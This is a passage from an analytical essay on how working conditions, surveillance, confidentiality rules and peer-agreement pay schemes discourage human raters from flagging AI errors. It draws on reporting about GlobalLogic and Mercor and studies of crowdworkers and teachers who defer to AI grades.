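Google also told Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* reports that Google gave the Guardian much the same answer in 2025. If that is right, a Google rater who passes a false answer would distort Google's estimate of how often Gemini is wrong, but would not teach Gemini to repeat the answer, as could happen with a preference label used to train a reward model.

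Averaging many ratings removes much of the random error from such an estimate, but not an error that most raters make in the same direction. If 10% of answers contain an error and raters report 60% of these errors, the measured error rate will be about 6%, ignoring false alarms. Collecting more ratings would make that figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

Google could still use the measured error rate to compare two versions of a model, as long as raters report the same share of errors in both. If they report 60% and the true rate falls from 10% to 5%, the measured rate would fall from 6% to 3%, and Google would correctly conclude that errors had halved. The comparison fails if the new version makes errors that are harder to spot or take longer to document. If the new version is wrong 12% of the time but raters report only 40% of its errors, its measured rate would be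 4.8%, lower than the old version's 6% even though it makes more errors.

Google's statement that ratings have no direct effect on its models may be accurate and still not cover the other work that GlobalLogic's workers do. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that Ricardo Levario, who joined in 2023, often rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products.

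### GlobalLogic in 2025

Levario was one of GlobalLogic's "super raters", who usually have advanced degrees. On 21 January 2025, he and other union members used the company's social channels to send a survey about pay and working conditions to all 1,800 of their colleagues. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned use of the channels during working hours. At a staff meeting, a manager encouraged the raters to keep chatting about films, food and pets, but said that money and days off were not appropriate topics to share with everyone.

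The next day, Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 a.m. the following Monday, and Levario had lost his job by 1 p.m., Fraizer reports. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that management told him he had broken the new policy on social channels. The union's complaint to the NLRB said that GlobalLogic created the policy because Levario had raised the subject of pay, then fired him for raising it.

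When his team's workload increased, a second super rater, Michael Bailey, said it would be nice to have their laid-off colleagues back to help. At a disciplinary meeting, which he recorded with consent, a team leader told him his efforts to "rally the troops" were having a negative effect. He shared the recording in a private union chat, and GlobalLogic fired him after a leader got into the chat and saw it. The company also fired a third worker, who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties might affect their right to join the union.

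When Fraizer asked about these events, Google said the workers were "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet", Google's parent company, and that Hitachi was responsible for their working conditions. Google told Eidelson that it chooses suppliers carefully and audits their compliance with its code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. The NLRB could do little at the time because President Trump had removed a member and left it without a quorum.

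GlobalLogic forbade content moderators to ask each other too many questions, according to Fraizer, while expecting them to be 97% accurate. This rule may have affected the quality of the ratings more directly than the more prominent ones, because a rater who suspects an error might settle the matter by asking a colleague who knows the subject. If raters can't ask, more of their suspicions will go unresolved, and they may let the answers pass.

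In HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), contractors on Google's AI products say that more than 200 of them lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. Andrew Lauzon, who had joined GlobalLogic in March 2024, asked for a reason and was told only that the project was in "ramp-down". The workers saw the layoffs as part of an effort to suppress protests over pay and conditions, but there are other possible explanations. GlobalLogic had already laid off hundreds of people early that year, and internal documents suggested that it was developing an AI system to do the rating.

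In an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Lauzon had also described an instruction that could keep raters from detecting errors at all. He said managers told raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini instead of spending an hour on their own research. If Gemini gives a wrong answer about a drug, it may well repeat the error when a rater uses it to check that answer, and the rater would then approve the answer in good faith.

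### What 160 data workers reported

Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 firms, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, so the survey's percentages do not describe Google's raters alone.

The researchers first tested the questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks, so people in such networks and workers with grievances are probably over-represented. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the survey, and a conventional margin of error would not account for who chose to answer. The study is good evidence that certain practices exist, but weak evidence of how common they are.

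Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those, or at least 35% of all respondents, often found it too short. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check that a YouTube video broke no rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A worker who took ten minutes was paid for only five. Another worker said the manager of Google's rating projects had warned them, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

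More than 60% of workers said they at least occasionally escalated or skipped tasks because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Workers who escalate a task at least alert someone that it needs more time, so time pressure did not always lead them to hide the problem. The rule against skipping matters partly because workers may use the same button when they lack time and when they lack knowledge.

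The 87% who "regularly" received tasks without adequate training appear to be everyone except the 13% who said it never happened. About 20% said it happened several times a day, another 26% several times a week, and another 37% at least once a month. Only 15% considered their training highly effective, while 36% considered it ineffective.

Many respondents could not easily afford to lose paid time. According to the report, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, although its separate figures for "often" and "sometimes" add up to 89%. A quarter relied on public assistance. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents received pay when no tasks were available. Thirty-one percent had been suspended at some point, usually without pay.

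At the median wage of $15 an hour, a five-minute task pays $1.25. A rater who spends another four unpaid minutes documenting an error earns that $1.25 for nine minutes' work, or $8.33 an hour. If one task in ten contains an error that takes this long to document, the rater's average falls to $13.89 an hour. Over the median week of 29 paid hours, the rater would earn $435 and spend another two hours and twenty minutes, worth $35, documenting about 35 errors without pay. The rater could avoid the unpaid work by writing each report within the task's five minutes, but that would leave only one minute to check the answer.

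The calculation uses an invented error rate and an invented four minutes to show how the effort threshold from the previous section could rise at work. It doesn't measure how often raters skip a report, and the survey report gives no figure for errors that workers noticed but didn't flag.

Interviewed workers who rated AI answers were often frustrated that they could not give detailed feedback that might improve the tool. This implies that they noticed things the rating form had no place for. An evaluator at Cynet, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, recalled a model's claim that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, and called it "completely false". The evaluator noticed the error, but the report does not describe what happened to it next.

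Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, described a different obstacle on Google projects. Her team felt that it spent a quarter of the day answering client complaints about errors. The client wanted the writers to prove that its AI tool had introduced an error, which meant searching through old versions of the text. The writers also had to fix all of the tool's errors before the client received the content. If they do this without recording where each error came from, neither the client nor the people who maintain the tool can learn from the errors.

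The same survey also includes a former worker for the platform Outlier who had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if it didn't. This rewards red-teamers for reporting an error, but it could lead them to submit the first minor failure they find rather than spend the remaining time looking for a serious one.

### Experts under the same pressure in 2026

Higher pay has not removed these problems. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reported in November 2026 that platforms such as Mercor were offering professionals $100 an hour or more. At $100 an hour, four unpaid minutes cost the expert $6.67. Many of Mercor's contractors took the work because their own profession had stopped hiring, though an expert may have more savings and other work to fall back on.

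Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this kind of work for a feature in The Verge, which Longreads summarised. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) is a Chinese version. Most of the workers asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One of them, Katya, had lost work in content marketing to AI. She signed a contract with Mercor that required monitoring software on her computer and joined a project writing ideal answers and scoring guides. The project paused two days after she started, and several days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. She had been counting on the money to rent a flat.

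A later project was almost identical, but she also had to find requests the model failed to handle, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose during a project while time and pay fell. Mercor removed people who could not keep up and replaced them with new recruits.

Chris, a former television writer, worked under the program Insightful, which monitored his computer and timed him to the second. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive, and he was asked whether he had been working after a few minutes without typing. Software that treats typing as a sign of work is badly suited to checking, because someone reading a long answer closely may type nothing for several minutes. Contractors have also complained to Bloomberg about intrusive surveillance at Mercor, according to Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*.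 The data companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and stop people from cheating.

Chris sometimes saw a colleague write on the project's Slack that a difficult task had run over time and they hoped that was all right. The next day the colleague would be gone. Chris could not know why they had left, but he began switching Insightful off while he read instructions. If he went over the time limit, he stopped the timer and finished the task without pay.

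This is a documented case of workers staying silent, though about time limits rather than a model's errors. If enough people hide their overruns, the limit will look reasonable in the timing data, and managers may shorten it again. For a retail specialist in the same report, the time allowed for one kind of task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompt harder to answer, which the data companies forbid.

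Contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for using AI to do their tasks. One told Cox that it happened "all the time", and another showed a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Under an internal document, reviewers were to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, looking for repetitive words, certain punctuation and unusually fast work. They were not to tell raters why they suspected them, because an explanation would make AI use easier to hide. A contractor who speeds up to avoid losing work for slowness can therefore attract suspicion.

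The ban makes sense because a company that pays for human judgement does not want one chatbot's opinion of another, and a rater who asks ChatGPT to check an answer may miss errors that both models make. The secrecy about suspicions is harder on honest raters because they cannot tell what made their comments look artificial. Some might write shorter comments to be safe, although there is no evidence yet that they do.

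### What raters may say, and to whom

Confidentiality agreements limit whom a rater can tell about a problem. The Mercor contractors in 凤凰网's account knew their projects by code names and the developer only as "the client". If they worked out who the client was, their contracts forbade them to tell anyone, including colleagues. One agreement allowed them to say only that they were contributing expertise in a particular field to improve a leading AI lab's models. Workers were so afraid of a breach that they replaced even the code names on public forums, using "Poe" for "Raven", for example.

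These agreements do not stop a rater from marking an answer as wrong, so they cannot explain why raters fail to report errors within a task. They matter more when a problem does not fit the form. Suppose a rater sees the same false claim about a vaccine in thirty conversations and suspects a fault in the model. Marking thirty answers as wrong may not reveal the pattern, and the rater may not know which company to write to. That leaves a supervisor at the data firm, who may have a deadline and may also decide who stays on the project.

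Raters who report a pattern may never learn whether anyone acted on it. According to Tangermann, one GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that raters had no idea where their work went or what it was used for. This could encourage acquiescent silence, in which people stay quiet because they don't expect speaking up to change anything.

### From fear of complaining to silence about errors

Fairly direct evidence shows that some raters keep quiet about their working conditions. A contractor at Digitive, which supplies workers to GlobalLogic, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had to "stay silent and not complain" about distressing content for fear of losing the job. Chris hid his overruns for a similar reason. No rater in these accounts describes recognising a false answer and approving it because a colleague had been fired.

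A dismissal might still make raters cautious about more than the conduct that led to it. Only 14% of the survey's respondents said their employer's standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and some never learned why they had been suspended. A rater who doesn't know what gets people removed has reason to avoid anything that draws attention, including a long dispute with a supervisor about a faulty guide.

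But flagging errors is part of a rater's job, while organising a union is not. A rater who approves everything can also lose work for poor accuracy. I expect fear to suppress complaints about guides, deadlines and supervisors before it suppresses routine error reports.

Some evidence goes against even that expectation. The union said in its complaint that Levario's dismissal had a chilling effect on his colleagues, but according to Fraizer, union membership at GlobalLogic tripled afterwards. Rachael Sawyer, a subcontractor there, said that people first froze in response to the "culture of fear", and that organising then made them ready to fight. However, these accounts concern joining a union, which gives a worker allies, whereas a rater usually flags an answer alone.

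The companies could test the connection with data some of them already have. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the firm scores raters every week on quality control tasks. If GlobalLogic keeps similar records, it could measure how often its raters flagged known errors before and after February 2025, then compare the change with the one at another Google supplier. If, for example, the rate fell from 60% to 51% at GlobalLogic and from 58% to 57% at the other supplier, the extra drop of eight percentage points would suggest that something at GlobalLogic had reduced flagging.

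Only private interviews could show whether that was fear, distraction or a heavier workload. The comparison would also have to use the same raters throughout, because the layoffs changed who was left to flag errors.

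## Quality checks that pay raters for agreeing with each other

Raters can lose money by flagging an error even when no supervisor objects, because some clients check each answer against other raters' answers. Between November 2022 and January 2023, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 people who had commissioned data work for AI systems, 46 of them on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk (*The Problems with Proxies*, 2024). Some of these clients treated the most common answer as correct and rejected submissions that differed. Clients on Mechanical Turk don't pay for work they reject.

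### What each check catches

Comparing raters is an easy way to find people who aren't doing the work. Suppose raters mark a chatbot's answers as right or wrong, and careful raters judge 90% of them correctly. Two careful raters will agree on 82% of answers (81% where both are right and 1% where both are mistaken). Someone who clicks at random will agree with a careful rater on only 50%. After 100 shared answers the gap is about 32 matches, so a platform can spot the random clicker without knowing any of the right answers. *Learning to Incentivize* (Liu and Chen, 2016) describes payment for agreement as a common tool where nobody can verify the answers and the majority tends to be right.

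The comparison doesn't catch a rater who accepts every answer without reading it. Careful raters accept 82% of the answers in this example, so the lazy rater agrees with them 82% of the time, as often as careful raters agree with each other.

Gold questions, which have known answers and are mixed in with ordinary tasks, can catch this rater. If half of the gold questions contain an error, someone who accepts everything gets half of them wrong. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend questions that look like ordinary ones and have highly certain answers. In their experiments with preference labels on Prolific, a site for paid study participants, these questions revealed raters' behaviour better than traditional survey checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. But questions with highly certain answers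 are usually easy, so a rater can pass them all and still miss subtle errors.

Clients also screen raters by approval score, the share of a rater's past work that clients have accepted. Of the clients who spoke to Rothschild and colleagues, one required at least 98% and another 99%. A rater with 98 approvals out of 100 needs 100 more in a row to reach 99%, so a rejection can cost a rater far more than the pay for one task.

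These checks have very different consequences for a rater who correctly flags an error that most others missed.

| Check | Consequence for the rater | Consequence for the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, same pay for everyone | None | The vote discards it |
| Majority vote, other answers rejected | No pay and a lower approval score | The vote discards it |
| Pay for matching one other rater | No pay if the other rater missed the error | Depends on how the platform combines answers |
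| Gold question with a correct key | Passes | The client already knew of the error |
| Gold question with a wrong key | Fails, and may lose access to work | The client counts it as a mistake |
| Review by a supervisor | Depends on whether the supervisor sees the error | The same |

Wrong keys do occur. Rothschild and colleagues point out that researchers have found errors in datasets once considered a gold standard.

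### When a correct flag loses money

Economists use the term "output agreement" for paying people when their answers match. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) traces it to the ESP game, in which two players see the same picture and score when they describe it with the same word. Players who want a quick match start with the most common words. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls these schemes disguised guessing games and gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. The player does better to type just "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species.

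The payment rule, as *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) defines it, is a fixed sum for a match and nothing otherwise. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe the standard version, which compares each rater with one randomly chosen peer. Let w be the payment for a match, c the cost of the effort needed to flag an answer, and q the chance that the peer flags it. The rater's expected gains are

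flagging: qw − c

accepting: (1 − q)w

Flagging is worth more only if

q > 1/2 + c/(2w)

If raters earn 20 cents for agreeing with another rater and flagging an error takes effort worth 4 cents, flagging pays better than accepting the answer only when q, the probability that the other rater also flags the error, exceeds 0.6. If only 30% of raters flag a particular error, flagging it earns an average of 6 cents, or 2 cents after subtracting the effort, while accepting the answer earns an average of 14 cents. A rater who flags the error therefore gives up 12 cents on average, even if they are certain it is an error.

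In the earlier model of effort, raters became more willing to flag an error as they grew surer of it. When pay depends on agreement, being surer makes them more willing only if it helps them predict what the peer will do. A pharmacologist who recognises a dangerous dose may be certain of the error and also certain that most other raters will miss it. Paying for agreement therefore discourages the reports that only an expert could make.

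Some raters will flag such errors anyway because they overestimate how many others share their view, a bias Lehmann calls the false-consensus effect. A rater who thinks that 70% of peers will flag an answer expects to earn 10 cents by flagging it and 6 by accepting it. If only 30% do, the rater earns less than expected and may learn not to report such errors.

Silence can also persist when everyone sees the error. Suppose every rater notices a false date but expects the others to accept it. A rater who flags it alone matches nobody and loses 4 cents in effort, while one who accepts it earns 20 cents, so the silence is stable. Flagging would also be stable if every rater expected the others to flag the date, since a flag would earn 16 cents after effort and an acceptance nothing. But each rater would be 4 cents worse off than if they had all stayed silent.

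A small change can tip a group between flagging errors and accepting them. If 65% of raters notice an error and all of them flag it, flagging earns 9 cents and accepting earns 7. If one in ten of those raters stops flagging, the share who flag falls to 58.5%, and accepting pays more for the rest.

Comparing each rater with more people doesn't solve the problem, because it makes a correct but unusual flag even less likely to earn anything. If raters must match the majority of five peers, an error that 80% of raters flag has a 94% chance of getting a majority, while an error that 30% flag has only a 16% chance.

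Raters who care about accuracy may resist the incentive that the formula describes. There is little public information on how many AI developers pay this way. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that annotation for language models relied on an honour code or on cumbersome expert checks.

### Rejection and guesswork on Mechanical Turk

Research on Mechanical Turk gives some idea of how raters respond when a client can refuse to pay. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which 94% of crowdworkers had at some point had work rejected or gone without pay for it. The figure does not show how often clients reject work, because it includes anyone with even one rejection in thousands of tasks. But even occasional rejections matter when the approval cut-off is 98% or 99%.

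According to Díaz and colleagues, unclear instructions often lead to rejections, and workers lack good channels for asking about them. Clients can also block workers who offer feedback. Rothschild and colleagues add that workers usually have to flag problems online, through an intermediary, to someone with much more power. They also describe a campaign against mass rejections, in which clients refuse to pay for sound work they have already received. Workers may then have to take very badly paid tasks to rebuild their scores.

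In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) studied how Mechanical Turk workers decide whether a tweet is misogynistic hate speech. They collected labels from 109 workers and interviewed nine others. All nine did crowdwork mainly for the money, and most put the client's instructions ahead of their own opinion. One said that "being subjective is a big no-no for me on MTurk", because many clients refuse to pay for work on subjective grounds. Another followed clients' definitions of hate speech even when disagreeing with them, because workers who ignored the instructions could lose the payment and future tasks from that client.

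The same worker also admitted that putting personal values first sometimes got them into trouble, but thought it was worth it. A third worker felt that long experience on the platform gave them enough power to take their own stance. Some raters evidently disagree despite the fear of rejection, and those with a secure record may find it easier to do so.

Following a client's definition of hate speech is also a normal part of the job. The interviews show that workers set their own judgement aside to get paid, but not how often this leads them to submit labels they believe are wrong.

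The larger group's labels show how risky it would be for a worker's pay to depend on a peer. When workers first sorted tweets into hate speech and everything else, they made 556 judgments of tweets that the researchers' experts considered hateful, and marked the tweet as hateful in 279 of them (50%). If Hettiachchi and colleagues had paid workers 20 cents for matching a peer, and flagging a tweet had taken effort worth 4 cents to the worker, a worker who agreed with the experts would have earned about 6 cents, after subtracting effort, for flagging the tweet and 10 for calling it harmless. These are averages, and some tweets would have been safer to flag than others.

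In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025. They argue that majority votes treat minority views as noise, and that the threat of non-payment leads workers to guess what the client wants. In one of the studies they cite, changing who sat on a panel altered 14% of its verdicts on whether comments were toxic. Munir and colleagues want developers to preserve such disagreements because the questions often have no single right answer. When raters disagree about whether a date is correct, there is a right answer, so a developer would want to find out which rater was right. But a dataset that records only the majority's verdict shows neither kind of disagreement.

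### Three layers of checking in India

Raters on a fixed salary don't lose a payment each time a peer disagrees with them. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom worked for annotation firms and labelled images for the car industry. They also spoke to ten people who managed annotation work and twelve AI practitioners who used the data.

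The firms checked the work three times. A quality analyst, usually one per four or five annotators, reviewed every label in every file. A senior analyst then checked a random sample, and a project manager did a final check before sending the data to the client. By then accuracy was usually around 98%, and some firms demanded 100%.

A lone annotator who is right has a better chance under this system than under a majority vote, because the analyst looks at the label itself. But one annotator remembered daily targets of 65 images for annotators and 250 for analysts, which leaves an analyst less than two minutes per image in an eight-hour day. The analyst also checks labels against the client's guidelines, so the 98% measures how well the work follows those guidelines, including any mistakes in them.

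Annotators had to redo rejected work the next day, and it didn't count towards that day's target. Firms commonly raised the target once most people could meet it. The annotator with the target of 65 images had started at 30. Annotators weren't paid for extra hours, so a dispute over a label could lead to an evening of unpaid work.

One annotator described questioning a client's rule about labeling roadside grass. The client had rejected the finished work because it did not separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guidelines had not mentioned. The annotator pointed out that the distinction made no difference where a fence stood between the road and the grass, because a self-driving car would keep its distance from the fence anyway. His superiors dismissed this as laziness.

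Wang and colleagues found that annotators' feedback rarely moved up the reporting chain. Only one of the 25 annotators described a successful suggestion, which was to add a magnifying-glass icon to the client's software. Others who see such complaints fail may stop speaking up out of resignation (acquiescent silence).

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Economists have tried to fix agreement pay with peer prediction schemes, which keep its main advantage of not requiring anyone to know the right answers. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a scheme for yes-or-no judgements that pays raters only for agreeing more often than they would by chance.

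The platform gives a rater one point for agreeing with a peer on an answer and none for disagreeing. It then uses other answers that the two judged separately to work out how often they would agree if each flagged answers at random at their usual rate, and subtracts this figure from the score. If both raters flag 18% of answers, as careful raters do in the example with 10% errors, they would agree by chance on 0.18² + 0.82², or about 70%. They actually agree on 82%, so each earns an average of 0.12 points per answer. If everyone accepts every answer, they always agree, but the agreement expected by chance is also 100%, so they earn nothing.

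The subtraction also helps a rater who notices an unusual error. Each flag raises the rater's own flagging rate. When peers flag rarely, this lowers the chance agreement that the platform deducts on other answers. If f is the share of all answers that peers flag, the full effect of flagging an answer instead of accepting it is 2(q − f) points. With a point worth w, flagging pays if

q > f + c/(2w)

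The formula for plain agreement pay is the same, except that it has 1/2 in place of f. Suppose peers flag 10% of all answers, a point is worth 20 cents, and flagging takes effort worth 4 cents. Under plain agreement pay, reporting an error is worthwhile only if more than 60% of raters flag it. With f, the threshold falls to 20%, so reporting an error that 30% of raters flag brings a net gain of 4 cents.

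Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work is the best-paid stable outcome under their scheme. Gao and colleagues objected that the proof assumes raters can coordinate only on their careful judgements. In practice, raters can also coordinate on superficial features, such as an answer's length. Suppose that one answer in five is long and that all raters flag the long ones without reading them. They always agree, while chance agreement is 68%, so each earns 0.32 points per answer, almost three times as much as careful raters. Gao and colleagues proved that no scheme based only on raters' reports can rule out such outcomes in every setting, unless its designer already knows how raters' judgements are distributed.

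Raters would still need some way to settle on the same shortcut. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully and a fourth in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

### Answers more common than raters expected

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each rater gives a verdict and predicts how other raters will answer. Raters are rewarded for accurate predictions and for verdicts that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The score for a verdict is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share.

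Suppose 30% of raters flag an answer, but everyone predicted that 15% would. Each rater in that minority scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69. Each rater in the majority scores less, ln(0.70/0.85) or −0.19, because 70% accepted the answer and everyone had predicted 85%.

In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues used the same comparison to choose an answer rather than set a payment. Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects the verdict that more people gave than the group predicted. If 30% of raters mark an answer wrong and the group predicted only 15% would, the rule marks it wrong, even though a majority vote would accept it by 70% to 30%.

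The rule works when people who know something also know that others don't. Raters who spot the error might predict that 36% will flag it, while those who see nothing wrong might predict 6%. The average prediction is then 0.3 × 36% + 0.7 × 6%, or 15%, which is below the actual share of 30% because the raters who missed the error expect few others to flag it.

A shared misconception could produce the same pattern. If 30% of raters wrongly believe a date is false and the group predicted 15%, the rule rejects a correct answer. The method also needs many raters. With three, a single flag is 33%, so one careless click would count as surprisingly popular if the group had predicted 15%. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that the truth serum's guarantees require the number of raters per task to grow without limit, which no client could afford. Raters must also make a prediction for each answer as well as judge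 it.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these schemes and concluded that none can yet be recommended for practical use, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. The main obstacle is the schemes' complexity. An incentive can't influence raters who don't understand how their answers affect their pay, and few people will study a logarithmic scoring rule to do a five-minute task.

Simpler versions look more promising. Lehmann describes an experiment in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Those who learned that they would earn most by predicting a skilled group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive for accuracy. Participants may have expected the skilled group to be close to the truth. Raters have less reason to expect that of a random peer.

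### Comparing a few answers with a trusted reviewer

Gao and colleagues propose paying raters for matching a trusted reviewer instead of their peers. The reviewer judges a random share of the answers, and the client pays raters for each match on those and a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose the reviewer checks 10% of answers, a match earns $2, and the reviewer would catch a particular error 90% of the time. A rater who flags the error earns an average bonus of 18 cents, or 14 cents after subtracting 4 cents for the effort. A rater who accepts the answer earns an average of 2 cents. These amounts stay the same even if every other rater missed the error.

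Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random spot checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. Gao and colleagues proved that, under fairly natural conditions, spot checks alone need no more trusted reviews than a wide range of schemes that combine them with peer prediction. Two of them had also used spot checks in a large class where students graded each other's work, and reported that the system worked well over three years.

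The proof counts only the number of reviews and treats rewards as free, which is reasonable for marks or points but less so for money. Raters who dislike risk will also value a 10% chance of $2 at less than 20 cents. A company may therefore need more checks or larger bonuses than the theory suggests. Its reviewers also have to be good enough to recognise the errors that ordinary raters miss.

Clients could reduce the cost by using disagreement to decide which answers to review, a possibility that Gao and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose three raters judge each of 1,000 answers, 100 of which contain an error. Each rater has a 30% chance of flagging an answer with an error and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a correct one. A majority vote would catch about 22 of the errors. A reviewer who looked at every answer with at least one flag would see about 66 of the errors, along with about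 128 correct answers. The client would pay for about 194 reviews instead of 1,000, but would also have to stop penalising raters who disagree with the majority, or fewer of them would flag errors.

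## Teachers who let a wrong AI grade stand

Effort, fear of dismissal and pay that rewards agreement can all discourage people from flagging an error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) studied a task with none of these deterrents, and errors still went uncorrected. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise wrongly scored five out of ten, telling some that a colleague had graded it and others that an algorithm had. Each teacher then entered their own mark. Typing an eight took no more work than typing a five, and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, whatever the mark.

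### A five for work worth eight or two

The exercise matched the teacher's subject, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. A list beside it showed which of the five parts of the student's answer were correct, so the teacher could find the fair score by counting. In the harsh version, four parts were correct and the fair score was eight, so the suggested score of five was three points too low. In the lenient version, only one part was correct and the fair score was two, so the same suggestion was three points too high. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to one version and one source.

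They measured the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one, which they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the five alone had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

| Version | Fair score | Average gap, colleague's score | Average gap, algorithm's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

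In the harsh version, teachers ended 0.20 points further from the fair mark if they believed an algorithm, rather than a colleague, had given the five. After adjusting for county, subject and characteristics such as age and experience, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The headline figure of 22% is this adjusted difference as a share of the 1.38-point gap under a colleague's name; the unadjusted difference is 14% of that gap. The gap would grow by 0.3 points if one more teacher in ten left the five alone instead of awarding an eight.

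In the lenient version, the source made no detectable difference. But the estimate was imprecise, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, so an effect of 0.3 points could have been missed there too. When Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, they found that the effect of the AI label differed significantly between them.

Teachers also deferred heavily to a colleague. Assuming their marks all fell between the suggested score and the fair one, they left almost half of a colleague's three-point error in place when the error was harsh, and nearly two-thirds when it was lenient. Both amounts are far larger than the difference between the two labels. This deference matters wherever one rater reviews another's work, as some contractors on OpenAI projects do.

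However, no group of teachers marked the exercise without a suggested score, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap the suggested five caused. Some teachers may have had their own reasons to depart from a simple count. Several commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account. Leniency could explain why work worth two points received nearly four, but not why work worth eight received less than seven. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, registered a follow-up in which some teachers see no AI grade.

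The averages also don't show how many teachers would have flagged the error on a platform that only lets them accept or reject a score. A gap of 1.5 would appear if half of the teachers kept the five and half gave an eight, or if every teacher gave 6.5. Half would have flagged the error in the first case, and all of them in the second.

In the harsh version, the AI label had a larger effect on teachers who were under 51 (0.46 points), had a postgraduate degree (0.44), taught humanities (0.53) or considered themselves good with technology (0.49). The effect was small and not statistically significant for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that younger or better-educated reviewers defer more. But it gives developers no reason to assume that experts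 who are comfortable with AI will correct it better.

### What the teachers thought of the grader

After entering their mark, teachers rated the grader's ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning, on a scale from −5 to +5. On average, they rated the algorithm lower than the colleague. Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying that distrust did not make the teachers more vigilant. This describes the group as a whole, and individual sceptics may still check more carefully, as they did in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

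The researchers then estimated how much of the label's effect ran through each rating. This indirect effect is a product:

indirect effect = (effect of the AI label on the rating) × (change in the gap for each extra point of the rating)

In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for 0.22 points, or 73% of the total effect, and perceived responsibility accounted for 0.14 points, or just under half. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated them separately and the ratings overlap. The results suggest that strictness makes an algorithm look competent, and that teachers are reluctant to change a mark from a grader that seems competent.

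The ratings don't fit this explanation. If teachers thought the algorithm less able than a colleague, the first term in the product is negative, so the product can be positive only if the second term is negative too. That would mean teachers who thought the grader more able ended closer to the fair mark, the opposite of what we'd expect if they deferred to ability. Elsewhere in the paper, Goulas and colleagues write that the AI label raised perceived competence, which would fit their explanation but contradicts their own comparison of the ratings.

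The researchers asked teachers to rate the grader last so that the questions would not influence the marks, but a teacher who had left the five alone might then have rated it highly to justify the decision. Someone unsure of their own marking might also both defer to the grader and rate it highly. The researchers could randomly assign the labels but not the teachers' opinions, and they describe this analysis as suggestive. To find out whether perceived ability causes deference, they would have to vary it directly, for example by showing some teachers a record of the grader's past accuracy.

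### Automation bias in a flight simulator

The term automation bias comes from research on cockpits in the 1990s. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described the results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

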